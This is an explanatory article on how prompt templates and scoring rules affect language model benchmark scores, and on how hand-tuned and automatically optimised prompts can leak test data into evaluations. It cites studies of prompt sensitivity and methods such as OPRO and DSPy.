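# Hand-written and automatically optimised prompts in language model evaluation, and how to keep test data out of them

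## What a prompt template is and what a score under it measures

A benchmark for a language model is a collection of items (questions or tasks), each with a reference answer or a rule for scoring the reply. Whoever runs the benchmark usually places each question in a prompt template, which is fixed text with a slot for the question. Researchers write many templates by hand and generate others with a prompt optimiser, a program that proposes templates, scores them on items with known answers and keeps the best. Either way, the benchmark score measures the model and template together, and changing only the template can raise or lower the same model's score by several points, occasionally by dozens.

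Comparisons between models often depend on gaps smaller than that. Also, if a search selects a template because it did well on the test questions, the template will probably score higher on those questions than on new ones.

### From item to score

A full template has up to five parts. System text comes first and sets the model's role. The instruction describes the task. Demonstrations are solved examples that show the model what a good answer looks like. The slot for the question comes next, followed by the answer format, such as a request to reply with a single letter. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, write a prompt as P(x) = I + E + x, where I covers the system text and the instruction, E the demonstrations ("exemplars") and x the question. Papers on prompt optimisers usually fold the system text into the instruction in this way. The answer format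 tends to become part of I as well, but it deserves separate mention because scoring depends on it.

To score a model on a question, software inserts the question into the template's slot and sends the prompt to the model. It then applies an extraction rule to find the final answer in the model's reply. The paper *xFinder* (2024) distinguishes three forms the answer sentence can take: the bare answer, the answer after a lead-in phrase, and the question turned into a statement with the answer filled in. If the reply contains no such sentence, the extracted value is "No valid answer". Finally, the software compares the extracted answer with the reference and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

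Two common methods avoid extraction. In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer option and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. In the other method, a second language model, called a judge, receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and labels the two answers as matching or not.

A correct answer can score zero if the extraction rule doesn't fit the template. In an invented example, the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium, and the reference answer is B. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) published twelve templates for questions of this kind in *Flaw or Artifact?*. One labels the options [A] to [D] and specifies the reply format "The answer is [choice]". Another numbers the options 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:".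 Suppose the extraction rule searches for a standalone capital letter from A to D. Under the lettered template, the model writes "The answer is B" and scores the point. Under the numbered template, it writes "2. Carbon dioxide", the rule finds no letter, and the software records a zero.

The model picked carbon dioxide both times. A better rule would have converted 2 to B, and a judge would have seen the match. But the numbered template could also have led the model to choose nitrogen instead. The software would have recorded the same zero, so the score alone can't show whether the model's answer changed or the software failed to recognise it. Much of the disagreement over prompt sensitivity is about which of these explains a change in score.

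For a model M, a template P and n items, each with a question xᵢ and a reference answer yᵢ, the score is the mean over items:

S(M, P) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(yᵢ, M(P(xᵢ)))

P(xᵢ) is the filled-in prompt, M(P(xᵢ)) is the model's reply, and J is the scoring rule, including answer extraction. If the model gets 730 of 1,000 items right, its score is 0.73. Because every item uses the same template, adding more items reduces the random error from the choice of questions but does not remove the effect of an awkward template.

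### Three quantities a score may stand for

The simplest measure is the **fixed-template score**, S(M, P) for one template that the evaluator chooses in advance and uses for every model. Most benchmarks report this score, which takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. Sadjoli and colleagues call this approach model-centric because it treats the model as an interface that ought to handle any prompt it receives.

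Another option is to compute S(M, P) for many reasonable templates and report the mean, or **template average**, along with the gap between the best and worst scores. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) prefer to report quantiles of the distribution. They read the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could reach, and the 5th as what a user with no such skill might get.

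The **tuned score** is about a procedure. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define it as the performance to expect on new items after running a tuning procedure with a stated budget and using whatever it returns. In slightly simplified notation:

T(M, B) = E[ J(y, M(P̂(x))) ], with P̂ = Tune(M, D, B)

D is the set of labelled items available for tuning. B is the tuning budget: the labelled items, candidate templates and model calls that the search may use. The expectation is over draws of D, randomness in the search, and new items (x, y) not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues point out that the winning template's score on D coincides with this expectation only when there is no search.

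These quantities can disagree about which of two models is better. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template average | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 78 | 52 | 60 | 58 | 62 | 80 |
| Model Y | 71 | 70 | 67 | 72 | 70 | 74 |

A benchmark that fixed template 1 would put X ahead by 7 points. Averaged across templates, Y leads by 8 points, and its scores stay within 5 points of each other while X's range over 26. After tuning, X leads again. If the benchmark's designers had happened to fix template 3, Y would have ranked first, contradicting the tuned result. None of these numbers is wrong, but they suit different uses. A company that will run one application with one carefully prepared template has good reason to use the tuned score. For a chatbot whose users type whatever they like, the average is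 more relevant, or perhaps the lower tail of the scores.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested sixteen open models on finding rhyming words, using a large set of paraphrased instructions. When each model was scored on its best template, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first at 0.74, but their averages over all the templates were 0.17 and 0.15. The 0.74 is the best result seen on one sample of items, and Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check a template chosen this way on fresh items. Sadjoli and colleagues found that optimising the prompt separately for each of five models often changed the models' ranking.

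### How far wording and format move scores

Changing the template can shift every model's score by the same amount, which keeps their ranking the same, or it can change the ranking. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, compares its standard prompt with five rewordings, using a rank correlation to measure changes in ranking and a mean absolute difference to measure changes in score. Other studies do not always separate the two effects, and may use "sensitivity" to mean either.

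In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts: upper or lower case in field labels, the separator after a label, spacing, and whether list items carried letters or Roman numerals. They wrote a small grammar to generate formats that a person might plausibly have chosen, sampled ten per task, and ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with the same demonstrations throughout. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Later papers often quote the 76, but the median better represents an ordinary task.

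Sclar and colleagues also tested whether changing the format could reverse the ranking of two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under a different format about 14 percent of the time. Both results were statistically significant in roughly three quarters of those reversals. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so there was no universally good format to standardise on.

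Mizrahi and colleagues varied wording rather than format, collecting about 5,000 instruction paraphrases and evaluating 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. They scored each template on at most 100 items, so each accuracy has a standard error of around five points, but these changes are much larger than that. On 21 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases, different instructions led to statistically significant differences in performance.

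The paraphrases in such studies may not all mean the same thing. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, points out that if two wordings differ in meaning, a model that answers both correctly will look unstable. Mizrahi and colleagues had people check their paraphrases, and the checkers rejected about 10 percent in one benchmark and 16 percent in another. Removing the rejected paraphrases hardly changed the model rankings.

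PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, is meant to reduce the computation needed to evaluate hundreds of templates on a whole benchmark. In its basic form, each template i has an easiness θᵢ, each item j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The evaluator runs a small, balanced sample of template–item pairs, fits the θs and βs to the results, and uses the fitted model to estimate the results for the remaining pairs. The evaluator then estimates a score for every template and computes the average and quantiles of those scores. For 100 templates on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this takes about as many model calls as two ordinary single-template runs. Estimating the extreme quantiles takes more data than estimating the median.

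Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on all 57 MMLU subjects, using 100 templates for each. For most models, the gap between the best and worst template within a single subject averaged around 10 points. Part of that gap must be due to chance, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 100 scores, each based on a few hundred questions. When scores were averaged over all subjects, the differences between templates were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model under every template. A reported score for a single subject therefore depends much more on the choice of template than an average over the whole benchmark does.

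Newer models still have the problem, but in a different form. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering the prompts in ways that preserved the correct answer. The table gives the largest drop within each kind of change, in points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| | Typos and spacing in words | Padding with quotation marks, spaces or newlines | Added personas or emotional phrases | Reworded question |
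|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos damage the question, so they are only loosely relevant to templates. Padding and added phrases are closer to the differences between two templates. With those changes, the two commercial models lost between one and five points, while the small Llama model lost far more. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than they would be with full reasoning. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

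They also split the variance in correctness into two parts, one from items that are consistently easy or hard for a model and one from items that flip between right and wrong as the prompt changes. Flips accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and some answers would have flipped on a rerun of the same prompt. Shares this large are compatible with drops of only a point or two in the average, because items gained under a new wording can offset items lost.

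*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured these flips by keeping the template constant and rewording the questions, with at least five checked wordings of each. The median model got 37 percent of MMLU questions right under some wordings and wrong under others, and 55 percent of questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Variation between runs of the same wording did not account for the flips. When Qwen-3 8B answered TruthfulQA questions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 17.2 percent for answers to two different wordings. Different wordings also produced more disagreement than reruns in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

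In their results, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B have practically the same mean MMLU score over all wordings. But Llama-3 8B is 10 points more likely to get a question right under all five of five random wordings, and 9.3 points less likely to get it right under at least one. The mean doesn't show this difference, though which model to prefer depends on whether the user can try again. A report of an average over templates should likewise include the spread and, ideally, a record of which items switch between right and wrong.

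Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, asked where the published score falls within the range of scores that different prompts produce. They studied embedding models, which turn texts into vectors of numbers for search and comparison. Many of these models now accept a short instruction. MTEB, the main leaderboard for embedding models, uses one prompt per task, which comes from either the task or the model's developer. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six small models on eleven datasets, with about 40 prompts for each dataset.

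The BGE family's published scores on tweet sentiment and two other tasks were in the lower tail of what ordinary prompts produced, and in a few cases well below it, while the published score of Qwen3's embedding model on one retrieval task was near the top of its range. Most models' published scores were above their own median across prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. They add that it requires no bad intent, because a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development. When they gave bge-large its best prompts and left the other five models on their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. All six models have 0.6 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

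### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of crude scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each and scored the replies twice, once by the traditional methods (log-likelihood for multiple choice, text matching for most of the rest) and once by a judge model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means they put the models in exactly the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

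Human annotators checked a sample of the replies and largely agreed with the judge. The traditional scorer for the MATH benchmark already tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so a judge was unnecessary there, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either scoring method.

This is strong evidence that the scoring method causes the most dramatic swings, where a model's accuracy moves between 25 and 90 percent under log-likelihood scoring but barely moves under a judge. Some variation remains with a judge, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the annotators found that all twelve templates led to the same verdict on only 52 percent of the questions they sampled, and the rank correlation for the four open models was 0.50 even with the judge. Faghih and colleagues also saw answers flip, although they used judges for open-ended questions and symbolic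 checking for mathematics. Together, the two papers suggest that with good scoring the average is often stable, although a fair share of the individual answers change.

Sclar and colleagues based their main figures on which valid option the model ranked as most probable, so failure to extract answers from free text cannot explain the 7.5-point median. The gaps were wider with text matching. But ranking options by probability, or log-likelihood scoring, has its own defect. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so the same facts appeared in both training sets. On easy science questions in the language each model was trained on, log-likelihood scoring put the English model 5.3 points ahead. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

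A model gives a lower probability to an answer in unfamiliar words, even when it has learned the fact. Janeiro and colleagues propose paraphrasing every option, right or wrong, and scoring each by its most probable version, which shrank the gaps between their matched models. They also cite work by Molfese and others in which different ways of scoring the same benchmark gave results more than ten points apart. Evaluators should therefore report the scoring rule as well as the template with each score.

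A model that judges responses also needs a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can change its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judge models choose the better of two responses under two equivalent judging prompts. On a sample of only ten questions, one judge kept the same preference on eight and the other on seven. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different prompts and found that the ranking of four similar models changed under 36 percent of them. By contrast, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared three judging prompts on research-level mathematics and, after averaging 64 calls per solution, got nearly the same ranking of candidate solutions, with correlations of about 0.96. There is also no obvious recipe for a stable judging prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 judging prompts on six features of wording and found no feature that consistently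 made different judge models agree more. Hua and colleagues gave their judge an easier job than choosing between two responses, since it only had to match a reply against a known answer, and swapping in a different judge model barely changed their results on ARC-Challenge. Their remedy is well supported for questions of that type but less so where no reference answer exists.

### Training, probe and test splits

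Anyone looking for a better template needs labelled items to search with and separate items to measure the result. Evaluators usually divide the data into three splits. The training split contains labelled items that people or programs may use to build instructions and demonstrations. The probe split, which most papers call the validation or development split, contains labelled items for scoring candidate templates and choosing between them. The test split plays no part in writing or choosing the template, and the evaluator uses it only for the final reported score. A fixed-template score needs only the test split, provided nobody adjusted the template after seeing results on that split.

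## Templates written by hand

If a person writes a template from the task description alone, no test item has influenced it. Usually, though, the author tries the template on a model and revises it after seeing the errors. The fairness of the score then depends on which labelled items the author used in those trials.

### From task description to frozen template

Suppose a benchmark consists of short passages, each with a yes-or-no question. The template writer first reads the benchmark's documentation and a few solved items from the training split, then writes a statement of the task. The solved items can settle points the documentation leaves open, such as whether "no" is also the answer when the passage doesn't mention the matter. The statement might be "Read the passage and answer the question." *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool and public collection for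 hand-written templates. Its guidelines require each template to state the task in a way a non-specialist adult can understand.

To fix the answer format, the template's author needs the list of permitted answers, here "yes" and "no", but no further labelled items. The author also has to match the format to the extraction rule. In early experiments, Bach and colleagues found that prompts tended to do worse if they didn't list the permitted answers.

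Demonstrations come from the training split, and the template's author sees their answers because the template includes them. HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, uses five by default. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) drew a random example of each class for classification tasks, starting with the most frequent class, and showed the same examples with every test item. They ran each evaluation with three different draws. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst draw was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on one reading task, the original GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 across the three draws.

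Many authors now leave demonstrations out of their prompts. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, these zero-shot prompts had become the norm by early 2025 for models trained to follow instructions. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard for Arabic, used zero-shot prompts because the models it tested did not need demonstrations and the tasks would be harder without them.

The author then pilots the template by running a model on perhaps 20 to 100 items from the probe split and reading the questions, the reference answers and the model's replies. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program, has options for this. Its guide, *Your First Task*, suggests printing the filled-in prompts for five items and then scoring a hundred. By default, both steps use the split that the final run will score, which is the test split if the benchmark has one. An author who follows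 the guide and then rewords the instruction has let test items influence the template. Configuring the pilot to use another split avoids this.

A small pilot can expose a template that fails outright, but it is unreliable for choosing between two sound templates. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) had GPT-2 and GPT-3 models recall facts, with about twelve candidate prompts per type of fact. When they chose a prompt using five labelled examples, they gained only 20 to 40 percent of the possible improvement over an average prompt. They tried up to 40 examples on the smaller models, but this did not clearly help.

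The template's author then reads the replies that failed. When Mai and Liang (2024) ran the MMLU exam questions for *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Claude 3 replied in full sentences where the scoring expected one letter, so they added "Answer with only a single letter" to the prompt. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger failure. The older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 percent on easy science questions when the software compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but 26.5 percent, about the level of guessing, when it had to pick a letter. Its replies showed that it wasn't following the lettered format.

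Format repairs like these add little information about particular items. But if the author notices that several failures involve double negatives and adds a warning about them, the warning carries information from the pilot items into the template. This is legitimate if the pilot items are probe items, but it is test leakage if they are test items.

After each revision the author runs the pilot again and ideally records every version and its score. Finally, the author freezes the wording, the extraction rule and the model settings, gives the template a version number, and runs the test split once.

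### Ready-made templates

Evaluators can also take a template from a shared source. HELM's template for MMLU opens with a line such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." Five solved questions follow, then the new question with its lettered options and the word "Answer:". Liang and colleagues chose not to optimise HELM's templates, because they regard prompting as something a user does and think a model should work well with any natural prompt.

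Liang and colleagues also gave all 30 models the same prompts, which did not suit every model equally. T0++, for instance, received five demonstrations although its developers had designed it to work without any. When they tried other formats on a reading task, one format gave Anthropic's model an accuracy of 67.3 percent but cut the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model, from about 60 to 8.5 percent.

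Mai and Liang compared their MMLU results with the figures that the developers of 25 models had published. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower under HELM's template than their developers had reported. Of the 17 open models, 16 came within 1.8 points of the reported figure. Developers may have used prompts that suited their own models, but Mai and Liang note that some also tested internal versions that outsiders can't run, so the template may not explain the whole gap. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

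The LM Evaluation Harness has four built-in formats, which its documentation page *Prompt Formats* illustrates with a question about the capital of France.

| Format | What the model sees | How the software gets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| mcqa | The question, lettered options and "Answer:" | Compares the probabilities of the options |
| cloze | The question and "Answer:", without the options | Compares the probabilities of the answer texts |
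| generate | An instruction to choose the best option and end with "The best answer is" and a letter | Extracts the letter from the reply |
| cot | An instruction to reason step by step and end with "The final answer is" and the answer | Extracts the answer from the reply |

To choose a default for a benchmark, Biderman and colleagues first look for a procedure that language model developers agree on. Failing that, they use the benchmark's official implementation, then whatever evaluators agree on, and finally their own preference among the common versions. They put developers first partly because developers rarely change their habits and often don't let outsiders run their models, so copying their procedure may be the only way to get comparable numbers. The drawback is that the developers whose models the benchmark ranks have the most say over the template.

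That choice can greatly change a model's score. On the harder ARC-Challenge science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that switching from the cloze format to lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1 to 72.4 percent and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0 to 26.6 percent. They suggest that if lettered options had been the standard in 2020, researchers might have concluded that GPT-NeoX's training data was worthless.

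PromptSource offers many templates per dataset instead of one default. Contributors browse a dataset, write and document a template, produce variations and submit them for another contributor to review. The guidelines encourage five to ten templates per dataset, with varied wording. As contributors write, the tool shows them the filled-in prompt next to the original labelled item. It doesn't show a model's replies or scores, so they can't use it to pick the wording that scores best.

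### The T0 reporting rule

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used this collection to train and test T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. By then the collection held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions had helped to build it. The main tests used 11 datasets of kinds that were absent from T0's training. For each dataset, the researchers ran every template that posed its original task and reported the median accuracy and the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

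Sanh and colleagues refused to pick the best template by its score on the validation split because this "leaks information from the evaluation splits" and the test would no longer be truly zero-shot. They took the argument from Perez and colleagues, who hold that labelled examples used to choose a prompt count as examples the method has learned from. Sanh and colleagues reported their main scores on validation splits, which is consistent with the rule because they did not use those scores to choose a template.

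Sanh and colleagues suspected that the developers of GPT-3, their main point of comparison, had been less strict in choosing prompts. The GPT-3 paper gave one prompt per dataset. Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 with ten templates on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The published template scored 58.8 percent, against 63.5 in the GPT-3 paper, and the other nine had a median of 53, close to guessing. They concluded that the published figure probably came from the best prompt found by manual tuning on the validation set. Perez and colleagues also describe GPT-3's developers as trying different phrasings to improve validation accuracy. The difference between 58.8 and 63.5 is weaker evidence of tuning, because the wording was the same and OpenAI had not disclosed whether its public model was the one in the paper.

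Reporting the median score across templates avoids the advantage of choosing the best one, but it doesn't remove the effect of habits that the template writers share. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best ending for a passage, T0's median was 33.65 percent with the contributors' templates. After other researchers suggested that instructions were redundant for such tasks, Sanh and colleagues removed them, and the median rose to 57.93 percent. They reported both numbers, so readers can see that T0's original score was low partly because of how people had written the templates.

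### Strengths and weaknesses

Writing a template by hand needs no labelled data, which helps with a new benchmark or a rare language. Reviewers can read the template and spot an ambiguous instruction or a planted hint, and evaluators can give every model the same text. An author can also include knowledge that isn't in the test items. For example, the developers of Stanford CRFM's Arabic leaderboard labelled the answer options with Arabic letters because that better reflects how people use the language.

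The same freedom makes the score depend on who writes the prompt. Two competent people may write different instructions, and neither can tell which suits a given model better without testing them. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) call hand-engineered prompts labour-intensive and brittle. They raised average accuracy by about six points when they gave each model the best of several alternatives to HELM's default prompt.

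A template may also suit the model used in the pilot better than other models. Perez and colleagues found that the prompt with the best test accuracy for one model carried over reasonably well to models of similar size, but less well to others. If an author revises a template until one company's model stops failing, that model may have an advantage in the later comparison. Piloting on several models, or on one that isn't in the comparison, reduces this problem.

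Unrecorded trials are the hardest weakness of hand-written templates to detect. A program that searches for prompts can log every candidate automatically, but a person who changes one phrase on Monday and another on Thursday may not think of this as a search, and so may not record it.

### Silver's two planning prompts

Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, uses "fiddling" to mean changing a prompt to get a better score on a test set that is supposed to be untouched. To demonstrate it, Silver tested GPT-4.1 on ten tasks from Miconic, a planning problem in which a lift carries passengers between floors. Silver revised one prompt to raise the score until the model solved 80 percent of the tasks, and another to lower it until the model solved 30 percent.

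One prompt addresses the model as an AI planner, asks it to reason step by step about actions and their preconditions, and includes a short example of the output format. The other has no example and asks the model to imagine narrating a story in which an agent's actions unfold, then summarise the actions as a plan. Both contain the same formal description of the problem and no hints about the solutions. The story prompt is the one that scored 80 percent, though a reader might well have guessed the planner prompt. Silver doubts that a reviewer could tell from either prompt how much fiddling had gone into it or how much difference the fiddling had made.

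Ten tasks are too few to establish that the story prompt is better. Using the 95 percent Wilson interval, eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between 49 and 94 percent, and three out of ten with one between 11 and 60 percent. Even these ranges are too narrow, because Silver found each prompt by searching, and the calculation is valid only for prompts chosen before seeing any results. Silver doesn't give the number of attempts.

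Suppose twenty prompts all had a true success rate of 55 percent and every attempt at a task was an independent draw. There would be about a 77 percent chance that at least one prompt scored 80 percent or more and another scored 30 percent or less. Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks are harder than others under any prompt, so luck would probably produce such a gap less often. Still, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 50-point difference would remain on new tasks.

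But Silver's argument holds even if the difference isn't real. The ten tasks show that someone who wants a high score on a small test can get one with an ordinary-looking prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, with the 55 percent success rate supposed above, a paper that reported the 80 percent would overstate the model's performance by 25 points, and readers couldn't tell from the prompt. Silver's fiddling was deliberate, but small changes over a long project can have the same effect even when nobody intends to mislead.

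### What to disclose besides the final prompt

Researchers commonly publish the full prompts behind their final results. Others can then rerun the evaluation and look for planted hints, but they can't see how many other prompts the researchers tried or on which items. Biderman and colleagues call publishing prompts necessary but not sufficient for reproducing a result. They also ask researchers to report how much prompt engineering they did, and on which models and evaluation sets. Perez and colleagues want researchers to list every prompt they considered and the rule for choosing between them.

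A log could meet both requests if it recorded, for each version, the changed words, the reason for the change, the pilot model, the split and number of items, and the score. Readers would still have to trust that the log was complete. Silver admits having no good answer to how a researcher should report a process that amounted to varying the words until they worked.

Perez and colleagues warn against reusing a prompt that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark, because the new result then benefits indirectly from the labelled examples used for tuning. An evaluator who adopts a default template that began as a developer's in-house prompt usually can't find out whether it was tuned this way.

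Silver credits Nishanth Kumar with the idea of asking a language model to paraphrase the published prompt and reporting the paraphrases' results next to the main one. If a prompt scored 80 percent and its paraphrases averaged 55, readers would know that the result depended on the exact wording. The check takes little effort and doesn't rely on anyone's memory of what they tried. Silver also quotes Zahra Bashir, who would go further and choose prompts by their average performance over close variants, perhaps penalising prompts whose scores vary a lot.

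Comparing a prompt's score with those of its paraphrases can't prove whether the prompt was tuned on test data. A higher score may be fair, because an author who tuned the wording on a proper probe split may have found a prompt that works better. A similar score doesn't rule out tuning on test data either. If the author read the failed test items and added a rule that fixes them, a good paraphrase will keep the rule and score just as well.

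## Templates found by automatic search

A prompt optimiser automates the trial and revision that a person does when writing a template by hand. It needs a seed prompt or a description of the task, some labelled items, a scoring rule and, in most current methods, a language model that writes new candidate prompts. The weights of the model under evaluation do not change.

### The problem and the loop

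The aim is to find the template P, made up of an instruction and possibly demonstrations, with the highest expected score on new items from the task:

P* = arg max E[ J(y, M(P(x))) ], using at most B rollouts

A rollout is one run of the system on one item, including scoring the result. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in roughly this form, but also allows changes to the model's weights. An earlier version, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), covers only the instruction and has no budget.

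No optimiser can compute that expectation, because it would need every item the task could produce. It uses an average over labelled items instead, and considers only the candidates it has managed to write:

P̂ = arg max over P in C(D_train) of (1/|D_probe|) Σ J(y, M(P(x))), summed over the items in D_probe

C(D_train) is the set of candidates built from the training split. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) define their search this way and call the probe split the "selection split". There are too many possible templates to list, so optimisers build the candidate set gradually, in a loop.

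| Step | What the optimiser does | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Writes new candidates, often after examining failures | Training items and their answers |
| Score | Runs the model with each promising candidate | Probe items |
| Select | Keeps some candidates as starting points for the next round | Scores on the probe items |
| Repeat | Goes back to proposing until the budget runs out | Training and probe items, as above |
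| Report | Runs the returned template once | Test items |

In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, optimisers could read the text and labels of training items but had only restricted access to the content of validation items, which they used for scoring. Validation items still influence the final template, because candidates are kept or dropped based on how they score on them. Several early methods didn't separate training and validation items.

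### Early searches over tokens and instructions

AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, searches over individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. The template contains a few "trigger" tokens. For one trigger position j at a time, the program ranks every token w in the vocabulary by

e_w · ∇ log p(y | P(x))

where e_w is the vector that represents w inside the model, and the gradient is with respect to the vector now at position j. A high value suggests that swapping in w would make the correct answer more probable. This is only a linear approximation, so the program takes the top few tokens, runs the model with each of them and keeps the best. The resulting triggers often read as nonsense. The method also needs the model's weights, and Zhou and colleagues point out that gradients become expensive for large models and that commercial interfaces may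 not provide them.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model write the candidates instead. In their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a model receives several solved items and proposes instructions that could have produced the answers. APE scores all the proposals on a small random subset of the labelled items, drops the weak ones, and repeats this on further items until only a few remain. The score is either the share of correct answers or the log probability of the reference answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried extra rounds in which the model paraphrased the best instructions. These rounds improved the pool on average but tended to leave the top instruction unchanged, so the default method omits them.

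OPRO, the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), prompts a language model to write a new instruction that would score higher than earlier ones. The prompt lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, in ascending order, along with three solved items. Each step produces eight instructions, and a standard search runs for 200 steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5 percent. It reached 78.2 percent at step 6 with "Let's do the math!" and 80.2 percent at step 107 with an instruction that began "Take a deep breath".

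These percentages come from the 3.5 percent of GSM8K's training items that OPRO used for scoring. By default, OPRO has no separate probe split, so it uses the same items as examples and to choose the best instruction. Its developers reported that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. On the tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, OPRO scored its instructions on at most 50 items. With so few items, the highest of many scores is likely to be partly due to luck. A search can still find a better instruction if better candidates tend to score higher, but that instruction's training accuracy is not a usable estimate of its performance.

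The paper's main GSM8K table reports test accuracies, but for each pair of models it shows the instruction with the highest test accuracy. The choice of which results to report therefore depended partly on the test items.

OPRO also depends on a capable proposing model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the procedure on GSM8K with smaller models. With Llama-2-70B, the instruction OPRO found scored 28.0 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for the stock phrase "Let's think step by step". Current models write much better instructions, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

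Other methods from this period were modelled on evolution. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoPrompt as a method in which a language model combines existing prompts and alters the result. Its successor CAPO evolves demonstrations as well as instructions and penalises long prompts.

### Demonstrations from successful runs

Finding demonstrations is harder when a system calls the model several times per question, for example to write a search query and then to answer from the retrieved passages. A dataset usually includes the final answer but no example search queries or reasoning.

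*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a framework for building such systems, solved this by bootstrapping. The optimiser runs the whole system on training items and, when the final answer passes the metric, saves the input and output of every step as a demonstration for that step. A training item that contains only "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris" can yield a worked example with reasoning. The metric checks only the final answer unless the developer writes a stricter one, so the optimiser can also save faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

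DSPy's bootstrapped few-shot with random search, or BFRS, repeats this with different random selections of training items. It scores each set of demonstrations on the probe split and returns the best one. It leaves the developer's instruction unchanged.

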